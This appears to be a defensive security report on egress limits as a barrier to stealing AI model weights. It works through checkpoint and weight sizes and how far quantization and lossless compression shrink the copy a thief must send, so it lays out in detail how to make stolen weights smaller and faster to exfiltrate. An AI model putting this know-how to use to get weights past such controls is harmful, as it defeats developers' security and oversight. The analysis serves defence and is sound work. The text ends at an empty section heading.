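# Checkpoint size and egress limits as a barrier to the theft of AI model weights

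## What weights, checkpoints and egress limits are

An egress limit is a cap on how much data may leave a group of computers. Security researchers and AI developers have been working out how to use these limits to protect against the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. A leading model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes to several terabytes, so with a low enough limit, copying them out over a network takes weeks or years instead of hours. That gives the defender a chance to notice and cut the connection. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had put preliminary egress limits in place.

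### Parameters, weights and checkpoints

A language model is a long calculation. Its architecture fixes the form of the calculation (how many layers there are and what each layer does with the output of the one before), and its parameters are the numbers used in it. Training starts from more or less random parameters. A program compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, repeating this until the predictions are good. The resulting parameters are the weights. In the strict sense, a weight is a number the model multiplies by and a bias is one it adds, but the American research organisation RAND (2024) counts both as weights in its much-cited report on securing model weights, and that usage is convenient.

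The weights and the architecture together are enough to run the model, which makes the weights worth stealing. A thief avoids the cost of training, for which RAND cites figures of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and can use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Keeping the architecture secret gives little protection, because many engineers need to know it and it is small enough to memorize. RAND adds that a thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights.

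Each parameter takes up a certain number of bits. Sixteen is common in training. Operators who serve a model to users often round the weights to 8 or even 4 bits (quantization), which saves memory at some cost in precision. Eight bits make a byte, so

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

By this formula, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 should take 140 GB at 16 bits. Hugging Face, which hosts model files for public download, gives 131 GB. The discrepancy is probably due to units, since 140 billion bytes is about 130 gigabytes if a gigabyte is 2<sup>30</sup> bytes, as in much software, rather than a billion. The difference is too small to matter in setting a limit, and decimal units keep the arithmetic simple.

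Kimi K3, a larger model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.78 trillion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, one copy takes up 5.56 TB, according to a calculation in *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The files that Moonshot put online total only about 1.56 TB because the company released the weights in a 4-bit format, according to 凤凰网's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026). That is roughly 4.5 bits per parameter; the excess over four is presumably the scaling factors that such formats need, plus some layers at higher precision. K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for any one token (a word or piece of a word), but the selection changes from token to token, so a thief who wanted to run the model would have to copy all 2.78 trillion.

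The running example in this report is a hypothetical model of one trillion parameters at 16 bits each. Its weights occupy 10<sup>12</sup> × 16 ÷ 8 = 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, or 2 TB. They would occupy 1 TB at 8 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits. This size is realistic. K3 has nearly three times as many parameters, and Anthropic wrote of protecting "multi-terabyte model weights" in a risk report of February 2026.

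During training, developers regularly save a snapshot, called a checkpoint, so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. A checkpoint usually holds the weights and the optimizer state, which consists of extra numbers that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, keeps two such numbers, called moments: a running average of the parameter's recent error signals and a running average of their squares. The optimizer state makes a full checkpoint several times larger than the weights, and so slower to steal. But developers need it only to resume training where it stopped, so a thief who just wants to run the finished model can take the weights alone. A defender who bases the egress limit on the size of the full checkpoint will therefore overestimate how much protection the limit provides.

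### From bits per second to bytes per day

Network engineers measure speed in bits per second, but file sizes are given in bytes, and catching a thief tends to take days. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a link that runs steadily at one megabit per second carries 86,400 × 1,000,000 ÷ 8 bytes in a day, or 10.8 GB, and the total grows in proportion to the link's speed and the number of days.

| Steady rate | Data in one day |
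|---|---|
| 100 kbit/s | 1.08 GB |
| 1 Mbit/s | 10.8 GB |
| 10 Mbit/s | 108 GB |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1.08 TB |
| 1 Gbit/s | 10.8 TB |
| 10 Gbit/s | 108 TB |

Copying the example's 2 TB out over an unrestricted 1 Gbit/s connection, which is not unusual in an office, would take under four and a half hours. At 10 Mbit/s, it would take eighteen and a half days. In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, Karvonen (2024) assumed that GPT-4 was 2 TB and calculated that copying it out at a still lower rate, 1 GB a day, would take 2,000 days.

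### Why size helps the defender

Most secrets are small, which makes them hard to protect by limiting the volume of data that leaves. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) contrasts model weights with two such secrets, dissidents' emails and source code. A 10 Mbit/s link can carry 100 MB of source code in 80 seconds. To stop that kind of leak, the defender has to recognise the stolen data among the legitimate traffic, and a competent thief will encrypt or disguise it. A defender who limits egress only has to count the data leaving, whatever it contains.

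Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method of attack. In a companion post, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg (2026) imagines a processor under an adversary's full control, with a single wire that lets out at most 100 GB a day. At that rate, stealing the example model would take at least twenty days, even if the thief controlled every server in the building.

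The limit restricts how many bytes leave, regardless of their value. The training code fits easily within 10 GB, and a thief who compresses the weights before sending them gets more of the model into each gigabyte. The limit also only delays the theft, so a thief who goes unnoticed for twenty days still gets the model. Rinberg therefore describes the limit as a way to buy time for detection and response, and points out that detection is useless if the thief can take the whole model at once, because the weights will be gone before anybody reacts.

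### What the defender assumes about the thief

The protected zone is the set of machines and storage that hold readable weights and sit behind the egress limit. It is defined by readable weights because an encrypted copy elsewhere is useless to a thief without the key. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, calls such a zone a Weight Enclave. The enclave contains every system that needs direct access to the weights, including those for training, fine-tuning and answering queries. Code and requests enter, and answers leave, across a guarded boundary.

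*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) makes the usual assumptions about the attacker. It assumes that the attacker has already compromised the server, by whatever means, and can read the unencrypted weights. The attacker could therefore switch off any limit enforced by software on that server, so the limit has to sit on equipment the attacker does not control. The paper also assumes that the attacker is not a physical insider and cannot copy the weights to a USB drive, and so must send them over the network. Finally, it assumes that the attacker wants the weights themselves rather than an imitation trained on the model's answers, and that part of a model is worth far less than the whole.

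Egress limits depend heavily on the ban on carrying things out. Karvonen points out that weights can leave on a hard drive or through the internet connection, and that the connection is the sole way out only if physical security is perfect. No real site has perfect physical security, and 2 TB fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Greenblatt grants this but still thinks that forcing the thief into a physical operation is a large gain. That seems right, because somebody then has to be at the site, where guards can search and arrest them, whereas a network thief may never enter the country.

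Thiergart and colleagues note that limiting egress also assumes models substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and that the defender needs other controls where this assumption fails. A small model with many users quickly outputs as much data in text as its weights contain, so no cap that its users would tolerate could keep the weights from leaving.

### Rate caps and cumulative budgets

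A defender can set an egress limit as a rate, in bits per second, or as a cumulative budget, in bytes over a day, a month or the model's whole time in service. Although they behave differently in almost every other way, the two can allow the same average outflow. A rate cap of 9.26 Mbit/s allows the same daily total as a budget of 100 GB a day, and under either one, sending out the 2 TB checkpoint would take about twenty days.

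A rate cap limits how fast data can leave at any moment, regardless of how much has already left. A defender can enforce one with something as simple as a slow cable. The cap is weaker when traffic is uneven, because it has to accommodate the busiest hour. Suppose a service sends 100 GB on an average day but reaches three times its average rate at the busiest hour. The cap must then be about 28 Mbit/s, which allows 300 GB over a full day. A thief who uses the spare capacity in the quiet hours can take another 200 GB a day, or 2 TB in ten days, without disrupting customer traffic.

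A budget can be set much closer to actual use. If the same service had a budget of 110 GB a day, the thief would have 10 GB of slack and need 200 days, or would have to crowd out customers, who would complain. But a budget without a rate cap permits bursts. On a 10 Gbit/s link, a thief can use a 100 GB allowance in 80 seconds, too fast for anyone to stop that day's transfer. The defender also needs a counter that the thief cannot reset, and must decide what happens when the allowance runs out. Closing the link cuts off customers and gives saboteurs an easy way to shut the service down, while routinely granting more on request makes the limit a formality.

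The length of the budget period matters too. A daily allowance only slows a thief, but an allowance that covers the model's entire service life and is smaller than any copy worth stealing rules out theft over the network. That is the most ambitious form of Greenblatt's proposal. He would also use cables that physically cannot carry data at a high rate, in case the counting fails. Thiergart and colleagues reverse these roles, with a hardware rate limit as the hard cap and bandwidth accounting as an additional safeguard.

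### The four quantities a defender must find

To set a limit, or to judge someone else's, a defender needs four numbers:

- S, the smallest useful copy: the fewest bytes from which a thief could recover a model worth having. For the example model this is 2 TB if the thief takes the 16-bit weights as they are, and less if the thief compresses them.
- D, the traffic that must leave each day. Answers to users make up most of it in a public service, but logs and administrative connections count as well.
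- C, the cap, in bytes per day.
- T, the time in days from the first stolen byte to the moment when somebody cuts the connection. It includes the hours or days in which people investigate an alarm and argue about whether to act on it.

The exfiltration time is S divided by the outbound capacity the thief can use. In the worst case the thief can use all of it, so the defender should reckon with S ÷ C. That has to be longer than T, and the cap cannot be lower than the traffic the service needs, which gives

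D ≤ C < S ÷ T.

A suitable cap exists only if the amount of data the service sends out in the time it takes to catch a thief (D × T) is smaller than one useful copy of the weights (S).

T is the least certain of the four. It depends partly on the thief, who can send less each day to avoid notice but must then stay longer. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed chance of detection per day, which makes a slower theft riskier overall. A defender who prefers a single figure for T should choose a pessimistic one.

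Suppose the operator of the example model needs ten days to detect and stop a theft. If S is 2 TB, the cap must be below 200 GB a day, which can be well above the 100 GB a day that the service sends. If a 4-bit copy is good enough for the thief, S falls to 500 GB and the cap must be below 50 GB a day. The operator would then have to cut the service's outgoing traffic by more than half, or detect and stop the theft in under five days.

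## How much larger a training checkpoint is than the weights

The smallest useful copy, S, depends on which files the thief needs. The largest candidate is the full training checkpoint, which in the classic set-up is seven times the size of the 16-bit weights. Nearly all of the extra space holds numbers that only the training algorithm uses.

### Adam's two moments

At each step of training, the program calculates a gradient for every parameter: the rate at which the model's error would change if that parameter rose slightly. The simplest algorithm then moves each parameter against its gradient, in proportion to the gradient's size. But each gradient comes from a small sample of the training text, so it is noisy, and some parameters have much larger gradients than others. The algorithm introduced in *Adam* (2014) handles both problems by keeping two running averages per parameter. If g<sub>t</sub>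 is the gradient at step t, they are

m<sub>t</sub> = β<sub>1</sub> m<sub>t−1</sub> + (1 − β<sub>1</sub>) g<sub>t</sub>

v<sub>t</sub> = β<sub>2</sub> v<sub>t−1</sub> + (1 − β<sub>2</sub>) g<sub>t</sub><sup>2</sup>

The first moment, m, averages recent gradients and so smooths out the noise. The second moment, v, averages their squares, and its square root measures how large the gradients have lately been, whatever their sign. The constants β<sub>1</sub> and β<sub>2</sub> fix how slowly the averages forget. A common choice is 0.9 and 0.95, which makes m an average over roughly ten steps and v over roughly twenty. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam corrects them by dividing m by 1 − β<sub>1</sub><sup>t</sup> and v by 1 − β<sub>2</sub><sup>t</sup>. With hats for the corrected values, a parameter w changes by

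w<sub>t</sub> = w<sub>t−1</sub> − η m̂<sub>t</sub> ÷ (√v̂<sub>t</sub> + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a parameter's gradient stays at 0.002 for many steps. Then m̂ and √v̂ are both 0.002, and the parameter moves by the full learning rate each time. If the gradient instead flips between +0.002 and −0.002, √v̂ is still 0.002 but m̂ shrinks to about a twentieth of that, so the parameter hardly moves. Most developers now use AdamW, a variant that keeps the same two moments but also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

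### The 32-bit master copy

Training a large model uses 16-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic, because they are faster and take half the memory of 32-bit numbers. However, the updates are often too small to change a 16-bit weight. The usual format, bfloat16, keeps only eight significant binary digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so if an update of 0.00001 is added to a weight of that size, the sum rounds back to the original value. A thousand such updates in the same direction should double the weight, but they leave it unchanged.

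Developers therefore keep a second, 32-bit copy of every weight, called the master copy. The optimizer adds its updates there, and the program rounds the result to 16 bits for the next step's arithmetic. In *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, Singh (2026) trained SmolVLA, a small robot-control model, entirely in bfloat16 at its default learning rate, without a master copy. Rounding erased between 79% and 99% of the updates at the steps Singh checked. With the master copy, at most 0.2% of the weights stayed unchanged in a step.

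### Fourteen bytes per parameter

A checkpoint that holds all of this has, for each parameter:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight
- 4 bytes for the 32-bit master copy
- 4 bytes for the first moment
- 4 bytes for the second moment

That makes 14 bytes per parameter, so the one-trillion-parameter example has a 14 TB checkpoint and 2 TB of weights. *FastPersist* (2024), a paper on saving checkpoints faster, uses the same figure. Engineers also quote 16 bytes, a convention that *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) takes from *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into memory. The extra two bytes hold the gradient, which takes up memory during a training step. A checkpoint can omit it because the program recalculates it at the next step.

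Older published checkpoints fit the sum well. BigScience, an open research collaboration, trained the language model BLOOM in 2022. The model has 176.247 billion parameters according to *BLOOM* (2022), so the weights should take up 352 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, and the full checkpoint 2.47 TB at 14. During training, BigScience listed the 16-bit weights at 329 GB and the full checkpoint at 2.3 TB. These figures are lower, again because of the units. The weights should come to 328 GB in gigabytes of 2<sup>30</sup> bytes, and the checkpoint to 2.24 TB in terabytes of 2<sup>40</sup> bytes. BigScience later published a full checkpoint in its *bloom-optimizer-states* repository, which occupies 2.51 TB, within 2% of the calculated 2.47 TB.

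*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan et al., 2021) reports a 13.8 TB checkpoint for a model with a trillion parameters, as many as in the running example.

### Checkpoints in 2025 and 2026

It is no longer safe to assume that a checkpoint is seven times as large as the weights. The 16-bit weights are just the master copy rounded off, so a developer can leave them out of the file and recreate them on loading without losing any information. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Allen Institute for AI does this in its training software. The paper's checkpoint for a model of 166.7 billion parameters takes up 1,863.33 GiB (2.0 TB in decimal units), which is almost exactly 12 bytes per parameter. Everything else in the file, such as the position in the training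 data and the state of the random-number generator, fits into 0.04 GiB. The same model's weights would take up 333 GB at 16 bits, a sixth of the checkpoint.

Developers also store the moments at lower precision. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept both of AdamW's moments in bfloat16 and the master copy of the weights at 32 bits when it trained its 671-billion-parameter V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports no observable loss of performance. A checkpoint in this format that omits the 16-bit weights takes 8 bytes per parameter, or about 5.4 TB for V3, compared with 1.3 TB for the weights alone.

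Shrinking the master copy is harder. The training method in *M+Adam* (2026) can use a 16-bit master copy but needs a third number per parameter to compensate, so it takes the same 8 bytes per parameter. With an 8-bit master copy, it takes 7.

Adam's moments can also be stored in 8 bits, though the second moment is sensitive to rounding. The simplest 8-bit method divides the range up to the largest value in a block into 127 equal steps. If the largest second moment in a block is 1, any value below about 0.004 rounds to zero. Adam then divides by the small constant ε instead of by the square root of the true value, and the parameter jumps. Gupta, Celente and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States*, found that training with AdamW diverged early under this method. An older method avoids the problem by spacing the steps more closely where values are concentrated,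 and it cuts the memory for Adam's moments to about a quarter.

Some developers have replaced Adam for most of the model with Muon, which has no second moment. For each matrix of weights, Muon stores only the momentum, a running sum of past gradients that is the same size as the matrix. At each step it uses a short series of matrix multiplications to even out the momentum's strength in all directions, then moves the weights by the result. It does this from scratch each time, so it has nothing else to store. Gupta and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, a predecessor of K3, among the very large models trained with Muon. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek switched to Muon for most parts of its next generation of models and kept AdamW for a few, including the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back.

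Muon also works with the simple form of 8-bit storage, because it has no second moment to divide by. In models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, Gupta and colleagues cut the optimizer state by up to 62% with no measurable loss of quality. When they also compressed the moments of the layers that still used AdamW, the reduction reached 75%, but validation loss (error on text held back from training) rose by up to 0.5%.

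For the example model, whose 16-bit weights take up 2 TB, these choices give the following checkpoint sizes. The sizes for Muon are slightly too low because some layers still need both of Adam's moments.

| Contents of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size | Multiple of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights, master copy, two 32-bit moments | 14 | 14 TB | 7 |
| Master copy, two 32-bit moments | 12 | 12 TB | 6 |
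| Master copy, two 16-bit moments | 8 | 8 TB | 4 |
| Master copy, one 32-bit momentum (Muon) | 8 | 8 TB | 4 |
| Master copy, two 8-bit moments | 6 | 6 TB | 3 |
| Master copy, one 8-bit momentum (Muon) | 5 | 5 TB | 2.5 |

Developers make these changes to save memory and storage, probably without considering theft. But the changes also shrink the checkpoint by more than half, which weakens any defense that relies on its size.

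### What a thief gives up by leaving the optimizer state behind

The extra size of a checkpoint is a weak barrier to theft, because a thief who only wants to run the model can take the weights alone. The weights are easy to pick out. In the Allen Institute's format, every array is labeled as weights or as one of the optimizer's moments, because the developer's own software has to find the arrays again.

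Whether a thief loses anything by leaving out the optimizer state depends on what the copy is for. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a paper on checkpointing, says that the optimizer state is essential for restarting training and cannot be omitted. That is true for a developer who wants a run to continue unchanged after a hardware failure. Without the saved moments, the next update and every later one would be different.

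A thief has much less need to continue the training run exactly. People routinely fine-tune published models, or train them further on a new task, and they normally start with the weights and a new optimizer. On 16 October 2026, Singh counted 8,196 public models on Hugging Face that uploaders had tagged as fine-tunes of SmolVLA, and 825 tagged as fine-tunes of π<sub>0.5</sub>, a larger robot model.

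Singh's training runs on π<sub>0.5</sub> started from roughly what a thief would have. The released weights were mostly rounded to bfloat16, so the finer digits of the original master copy were gone, along with the optimizer's moments. Singh converted the weights back to 32 bits, built a new AdamW optimizer and trained for 2,500 steps. The resulting models succeeded in 97.7% of attempts at a set of simulated object-handling tasks. This shows that a 16-bit copy without optimizer state can be a good starting point for more training. However, the model had only about four billion parameters and was learning a narrow skill, so the result doesn't establish how well months of further training would work on a frontier language model.

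For longer training, Adam's formula gives a rough idea of how much training it takes to rebuild the moments. With β<sub>2</sub> at 0.95, the weight of the saved second moment in the running average falls by 5% at every step, to 0.6% after 100 steps. The first moment fades faster still. At the batch size DeepSeek used for most of V3's training, 100 steps processed about 6.3 billion tokens, or 0.04% of the total. A thief with the computing power to continue such a run could therefore rebuild the moments with very little extra computation. The widely used software library PyTorch sets β<sub>2</sub> to 0.999 by default, and the same fading then takes about 5,100 steps, which is still a small part of a long run.

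The risk is in the first few steps. At step one, the corrected moments are just the gradient and its square, so the formula moves every parameter by the full learning rate, including those whose gradients are mostly noise. This could undo some of what a finished model has learned. The usual precaution is to start with a learning rate near zero and raise it gradually, as DeepSeek did over the first 2,000 steps of V3's training. Repeating a warm-up of that length at the full batch size would use less than 1% of the original training tokens.

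This arithmetic calls for some caution. Tao and colleagues describe a run in which an increase in batch size still affected the loss curve thousands of steps later, although the second moment averaged over only about twenty steps. They conclude that the slow reaction of the moments cannot be the whole explanation. A fresh optimizer might likewise have effects that last after the moments have been rebuilt. Even so, a thief who left the optimizer state behind would probably need only some extra computation and perhaps end up with a slightly worse model. Avoiding that is a poor reason to stay on the network six times longer.

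The thief does need to know which optimizer the developer used. Gupta and colleagues report that a model usually fine-tunes best with the optimizer that trained it, so a Muon-trained model would usually do best with Muon. But the optimizer's name is only a few bytes long, and developers often publish it.

### Who might still want the whole checkpoint

The thief most likely to want the optimizer state is a rival developer or a government that has got into a training cluster during a run and wants to finish training the model. Having the state would let it avoid the rough restart. Reproducing the run exactly would also require the training data in the right order. V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would fill about 60 TB as plain text, at four bytes per token, more than four times the size of the example's largest checkpoint. A thief who used other data could not continue the run exactly, and the optimizer's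 saved moments would then spare it a few hundred or a few thousand steps of training.

Even this thief could move 4 TB instead of 14 TB for the example model and still resume training approximately. The 16-bit weights take 2 bytes per parameter, and two moments at 8 bits each take another 2. With Muon, which keeps a single momentum, the copy would be 3 TB. These figures assume that rounding the moments once, during copying, works as well as rounding them throughout training has worked for researchers. That seems reasonable, since the moments are running averages and any rounding error would fade at the same rate as their old values.

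Researchers have also worked on compressing whole series of checkpoints, mainly because storing them is expensive. BigScience saved a checkpoint every three hours, and each contained a complete set of weights, so the storage that receives them also belongs inside the protected zone. *ULPack* (2026) compresses a checkpoint without loss by using an earlier one from the same run as a reference. Its tests included 16-bit weights from part of BLOOM, saved 1,000 to 10,000 training steps apart.

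A thief without the earlier checkpoint cannot use such a method, because decompression requires it. But a thief who already holds an earlier version can take the new one out as a list of differences, so S for the new version may be well below the size of its weights. Singh found that in 40 fine-tunes of SmolVLA, a median of 22% of the numbers in six weight matrices were still bit-for-bit identical to the original. Those models were trained without a master copy, which freezes many weights in place, so the overlap would probably be smaller in a well-run training programme. A developer that has had one version stolen should still recalculate S before relying on the old cap for later versions.

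### Sizing the cap

A defender should therefore base the cap on the size of the weights, not the checkpoint. The operator in the previous section, who needs ten days to stop a theft, had to keep the cap below 200 GB a day. Dividing the 14 TB checkpoint by ten days instead gives a cap of 1.4 TB a day, which would be easier to work under but would let a thief copy out the 2 TB of weights in 34 hours. The lower cap also protects the checkpoint, which is larger and would take even longer to copy out.

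## How far quantization and lossless compression shrink the weights

Rounding the example model's weights to 4 bits each shrinks the copy a thief must send from 2 TB to 500 GB. For a large model, this reduces quality very little. Rounding to 3 bits reduces it somewhat more, and at 2 bits most methods do serious damage. Lossless compression, which preserves every weight exactly, takes about 30% off a 16-bit file but little off a 4-bit one.

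### Rounding a group of weights

The simplest kind of quantization takes a small group of weights and picks one scale, s, for the whole group. As *Float8@2bits* (2026) sets out, the program then divides each weight w by the scale, rounds the result to the nearest value the format can hold, and moves anything outside the format's range to the end of that range:

q = clamp(round(w ÷ s)).

It stores q for each weight and s once per group. To run the model, it multiplies them together again.

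Four bits can represent 16 levels, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. Suppose the largest weight in a group of eight is 0.070. A scale of 0.01 puts that weight at level 7 and the others at or below it.

| Weight | Divided by 0.01 | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.070 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.07 | 0 |
| −0.058 | −5.8 | −6 | −0.06 | 0.002 |
| 0.046 | 4.6 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
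| −0.034 | −3.4 | −3 | −0.03 | 0.004 |
| 0.021 | 2.1 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| −0.012 | −1.2 | −1 | −0.01 | 0.002 |
| 0.007 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 0.003 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |

No error exceeds half a step, or 0.005. Two bits allow only four levels, say −2 to 1, so the scale must rise to 0.07 to reach the largest weight, and five of the eight weights become zero.

Storing a 16-bit scale for every eight weights would add 2 bits per weight, so practical formats share each scale among more weights. But groups can't be too large, because a single unusually large weight makes the steps coarser for its whole group. If a ninth weight of 0.7 joined the group above, the 4-bit scale would have to be 0.1, and six of the original eight weights would round to zero. *DuoRate* (2026) describes two common formats that compromise between size and precision. MXFP4 stores an 8-bit scale for every 32 weights,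 for a total of 4.25 bits per weight, and NVFP4 stores one for every 16, for a total of 4.5.

This accounts for the 4.5 bits per parameter in Kimi K3's files. qtum's *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a set of compressed versions of the model, lists 2,723 billion parameters in the expert layers, which K3 uses selectively. They occupy 1,347 GiB (1,446 GB), or 4.25 bits each, as expected for MXFP4. The other parameters, about 57 billion, are stored at 16 bits and add 114 GB, which brings the total to 1.56 TB.

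Leaving scales aside, the example model comes to:

| Bits per parameter | Size | Weight compression factor |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 1 |
| 8 | 1 TB | 2 |
| 4 | 500 GB | 4 |
| 2 | 250 GB | 8 |

With scales, the 4-bit copy would be 531 GB in MXFP4 and 563 GB in NVFP4. A defender can use the round figure that leaves out the scales, since it errs on the safe side by understating the copy's size.

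### Quality at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

Quantizing weights to 8 bits rarely reduces accuracy noticeably. *Towards Green AI* (2026), which tested models of around 7 billion parameters, found that 8-bit integer methods kept accuracy high on every kind of task, while results at 4 bits depended on the method and the task. In one odd exception, *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested how well Llama-3.1-70B found facts in patient records and measured 95.3% accuracy at 16 bits and 92.1% at 4 bits, but only 65.1% at 8 bits. More bits should not make a model worse, so the problem was presumably that particular 8-bit scheme, and a thief could try another.

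Methods such as GPTQ, published in 2022, made 4-bit copies of large models practical, and by 2026 the loss at that precision was close to the noise in the tests. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports on a family of open models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters and takes up 706 GiB at 16 bits. With 4-bit weights, its average on three tests (following instructions, school arithmetic and short programs) fell by 0.74 points. The developers had also rounded the activations (the intermediate results of the calculation) for speed, and this caused the loss. When they rounded only the weights, the average rose by 0.75 points, presumably by chance. A thief sends only the weights, so the relevant loss for S is roughly zero.

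The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) compares A.X K2, a model for Korean and English trained at 8 bits, with a 4-bit version. The 4-bit version averaged 78.19 over eleven tasks, compared with 78.95 for the 8-bit model, and scored about 2.5 points lower on each of two arithmetic-heavy tests.

Quantization degrades small models more. In the *K2-Horizon* family, a 4-bit format lowered the score of the 3.7-billion-parameter model by 6.9 points and that of the 0.9-billion-parameter model by 5.3, while the 32-billion-parameter model lost nothing. *Towards Green AI* suggests that bigger models have more redundancy to absorb the rounding. Frontier models are far larger than most models that researchers test, so a defender should assume that a 4-bit copy is as good as the original. RAND also assumes 4-bit copies in its recommendations on limits.

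Below 4 bits, the loss of accuracy becomes noticeable. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports results for Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that occupies 96.8 GB at 16 bits and scores 67.9% on MMLU, a test of four-option exam questions on which guessing scores 25%. At 3 bits the model shrinks to 19.3 GB and scores 64.8%. At 2 bits it shrinks to 13.1 GB and scores 42.8%, or 50.3% with the paper's own method, which gives more bits to the experts that need them. The smaller DeepSeek-V2-Lite loses more accuracy. In *GEMQ* (2026), which also varies the precision from expert to expert, its MMLU score fell from 54.9% to 47.4% at 2.5 bits and to 28.6%, barely better than guessing, at 2 bits.

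*Any-Rate* (2026) tested compressed copies of four models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on eight benchmarks. The copies' average accuracy was 95% of the 16-bit models' at 3.5 bits per weight and 69% at 2 bits.

Multiple-choice scores probably understate the damage. *ProQuant* (2026) tested Qwen models of 30 to 35 billion parameters on harder tasks, where the model has to write out its answer. When one of them was quantized to 2.5 bits with an existing method, its score fell only from 96.4% to 93.9% on school arithmetic, but from 95.4% to 51.8% on competition mathematics and from 63.0% to 30.0% on a test of calling software tools. Customers pay for frontier models largely because they can do long tasks of this sort. A thief can download a good open model for free, so a stolen copy that no longer outperforms open models is hardly worth the risk.

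Compression can still go below 2.5 bits. At 1.5 bits, *ProQuant*'s own method averaged 67.3 over six tests on one Qwen model and 60.9 on another. The existing method averaged 62.4 at 2.5 bits, and an uncompressed model averaged 80.9. The compressed copies are clearly damaged, but the damage at a given size is shrinking as methods improve.

Published bit rates don't always measure file size. In the studies of Mixtral, DeepSeek and Qwen, the rates are averages over the expert layers, and other layers often keep more bits. *DuoRate* reports quality close to that of 4-bit formats at 2.9 bits per weight, which is the amount of data the processor reads while running the model. The stored copy, which a thief would have to send in full, takes 4.27 bits per weight.

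### Why 16-bit weights compress without loss

Some ways of shrinking the weights don't reduce quality at all. A bfloat16 number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The weight 0.046, for example, is 1.472 × 2<sup>−5</sup>, so its exponent is −5. Eight bits allow about 250 different exponents, which cover a very wide range of sizes, but a model's weights are nearly all small and of similar size. The eight weights in the table above have exponents between −9 and −4, and three of them have the same exponent.

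Real models show the same pattern. *ZipServ* (2026) examined three open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and found that the three most common exponents covered more than 67% of the weights, and the seven most common more than 95%. A compression program can therefore give common exponents short codes and rare ones long codes. The entropy of the exponents, the average number of bits the best such code would need, was between 2.57 and 2.74 instead of eight. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) found that the signs and fractions look almost random, so they have to stay as they are. Each weight then needs about 1 + 7 + 2.6 = 10.6 bits instead of 16, so the best possible compression factor is about 1.5.

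The format introduced in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* comes close, at about 11 bits per weight. It would shrink the example model from 2 TB to 1.4 TB, so an operator who needs ten days to stop a theft would have to lower the cap from 200 GB a day to 140 GB. This matters if the thief wants an exact copy, perhaps as a base for further training. A thief who would accept a 4-bit copy can shrink the weights much further by rounding them.

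### What remains to compress after quantization

Rounding to 4 bits removes most of the redundancy that lossless compression relies on. 8-bit floating-point formats still have exponents, and *To Compress or Not?* (2025) found that these hold between 2 and 3 bits of information. In the common 8-bit format with four exponent bits, lossless compression would therefore save between 1 and 2 bits per weight. The paper derives a theoretical compression limit near 4.67 bits per weight for weights with the usual statistical distribution.

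The evidence mostly suggests that lossless compression saves little on 4-bit weights. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) reports that several rearrangements of the weights revealed nothing worth compressing except the scales. In MXFP4 the scales make up 6% of the file, so even removing them entirely would save only that much. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), a survey, cites tests of the compression program ZipNN on models that were already quantized. Files in GGUF, a popular format for running models at home, didn't shrink at all, and others shrank by 9% to 15%, compared with about a third for the 16-bit files.

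*Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the entropy of models with up to 405 billion parameters. For formats that give each small group of weights its own scale, which are the ones people use, it found that lossless compression could shrink the weights by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3. That would take the example model's 500 GB copy down to between 385 and 455 GB. The paper also reports a factor of six to ten for plain 4-bit weights, which would take the copy down to between 50 and 83 GB, but weights that compress this much do so because rounding has already destroyed most of the model. A tenfold saving means that each 4-bit number carries only 0.4 bits of information, which is possible only if more than nine weights in ten have the same value, most likely zero. This happens when too many weights share one scale, as in the case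 of the outlier above.

Some newer methods plan the rounding and the coding together, using more levels than a fixed 4-bit format allows and giving short codes to the common ones. On a large image-generation model, *EntroPack* (2026) reached a relative error in the weights of 7.0% at 4.03 bits per parameter, compared with 9.1% at 4.5 bits for a standard 4-bit format. The file was therefore more accurate but only about a tenth smaller.

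### Models released at 4 bits

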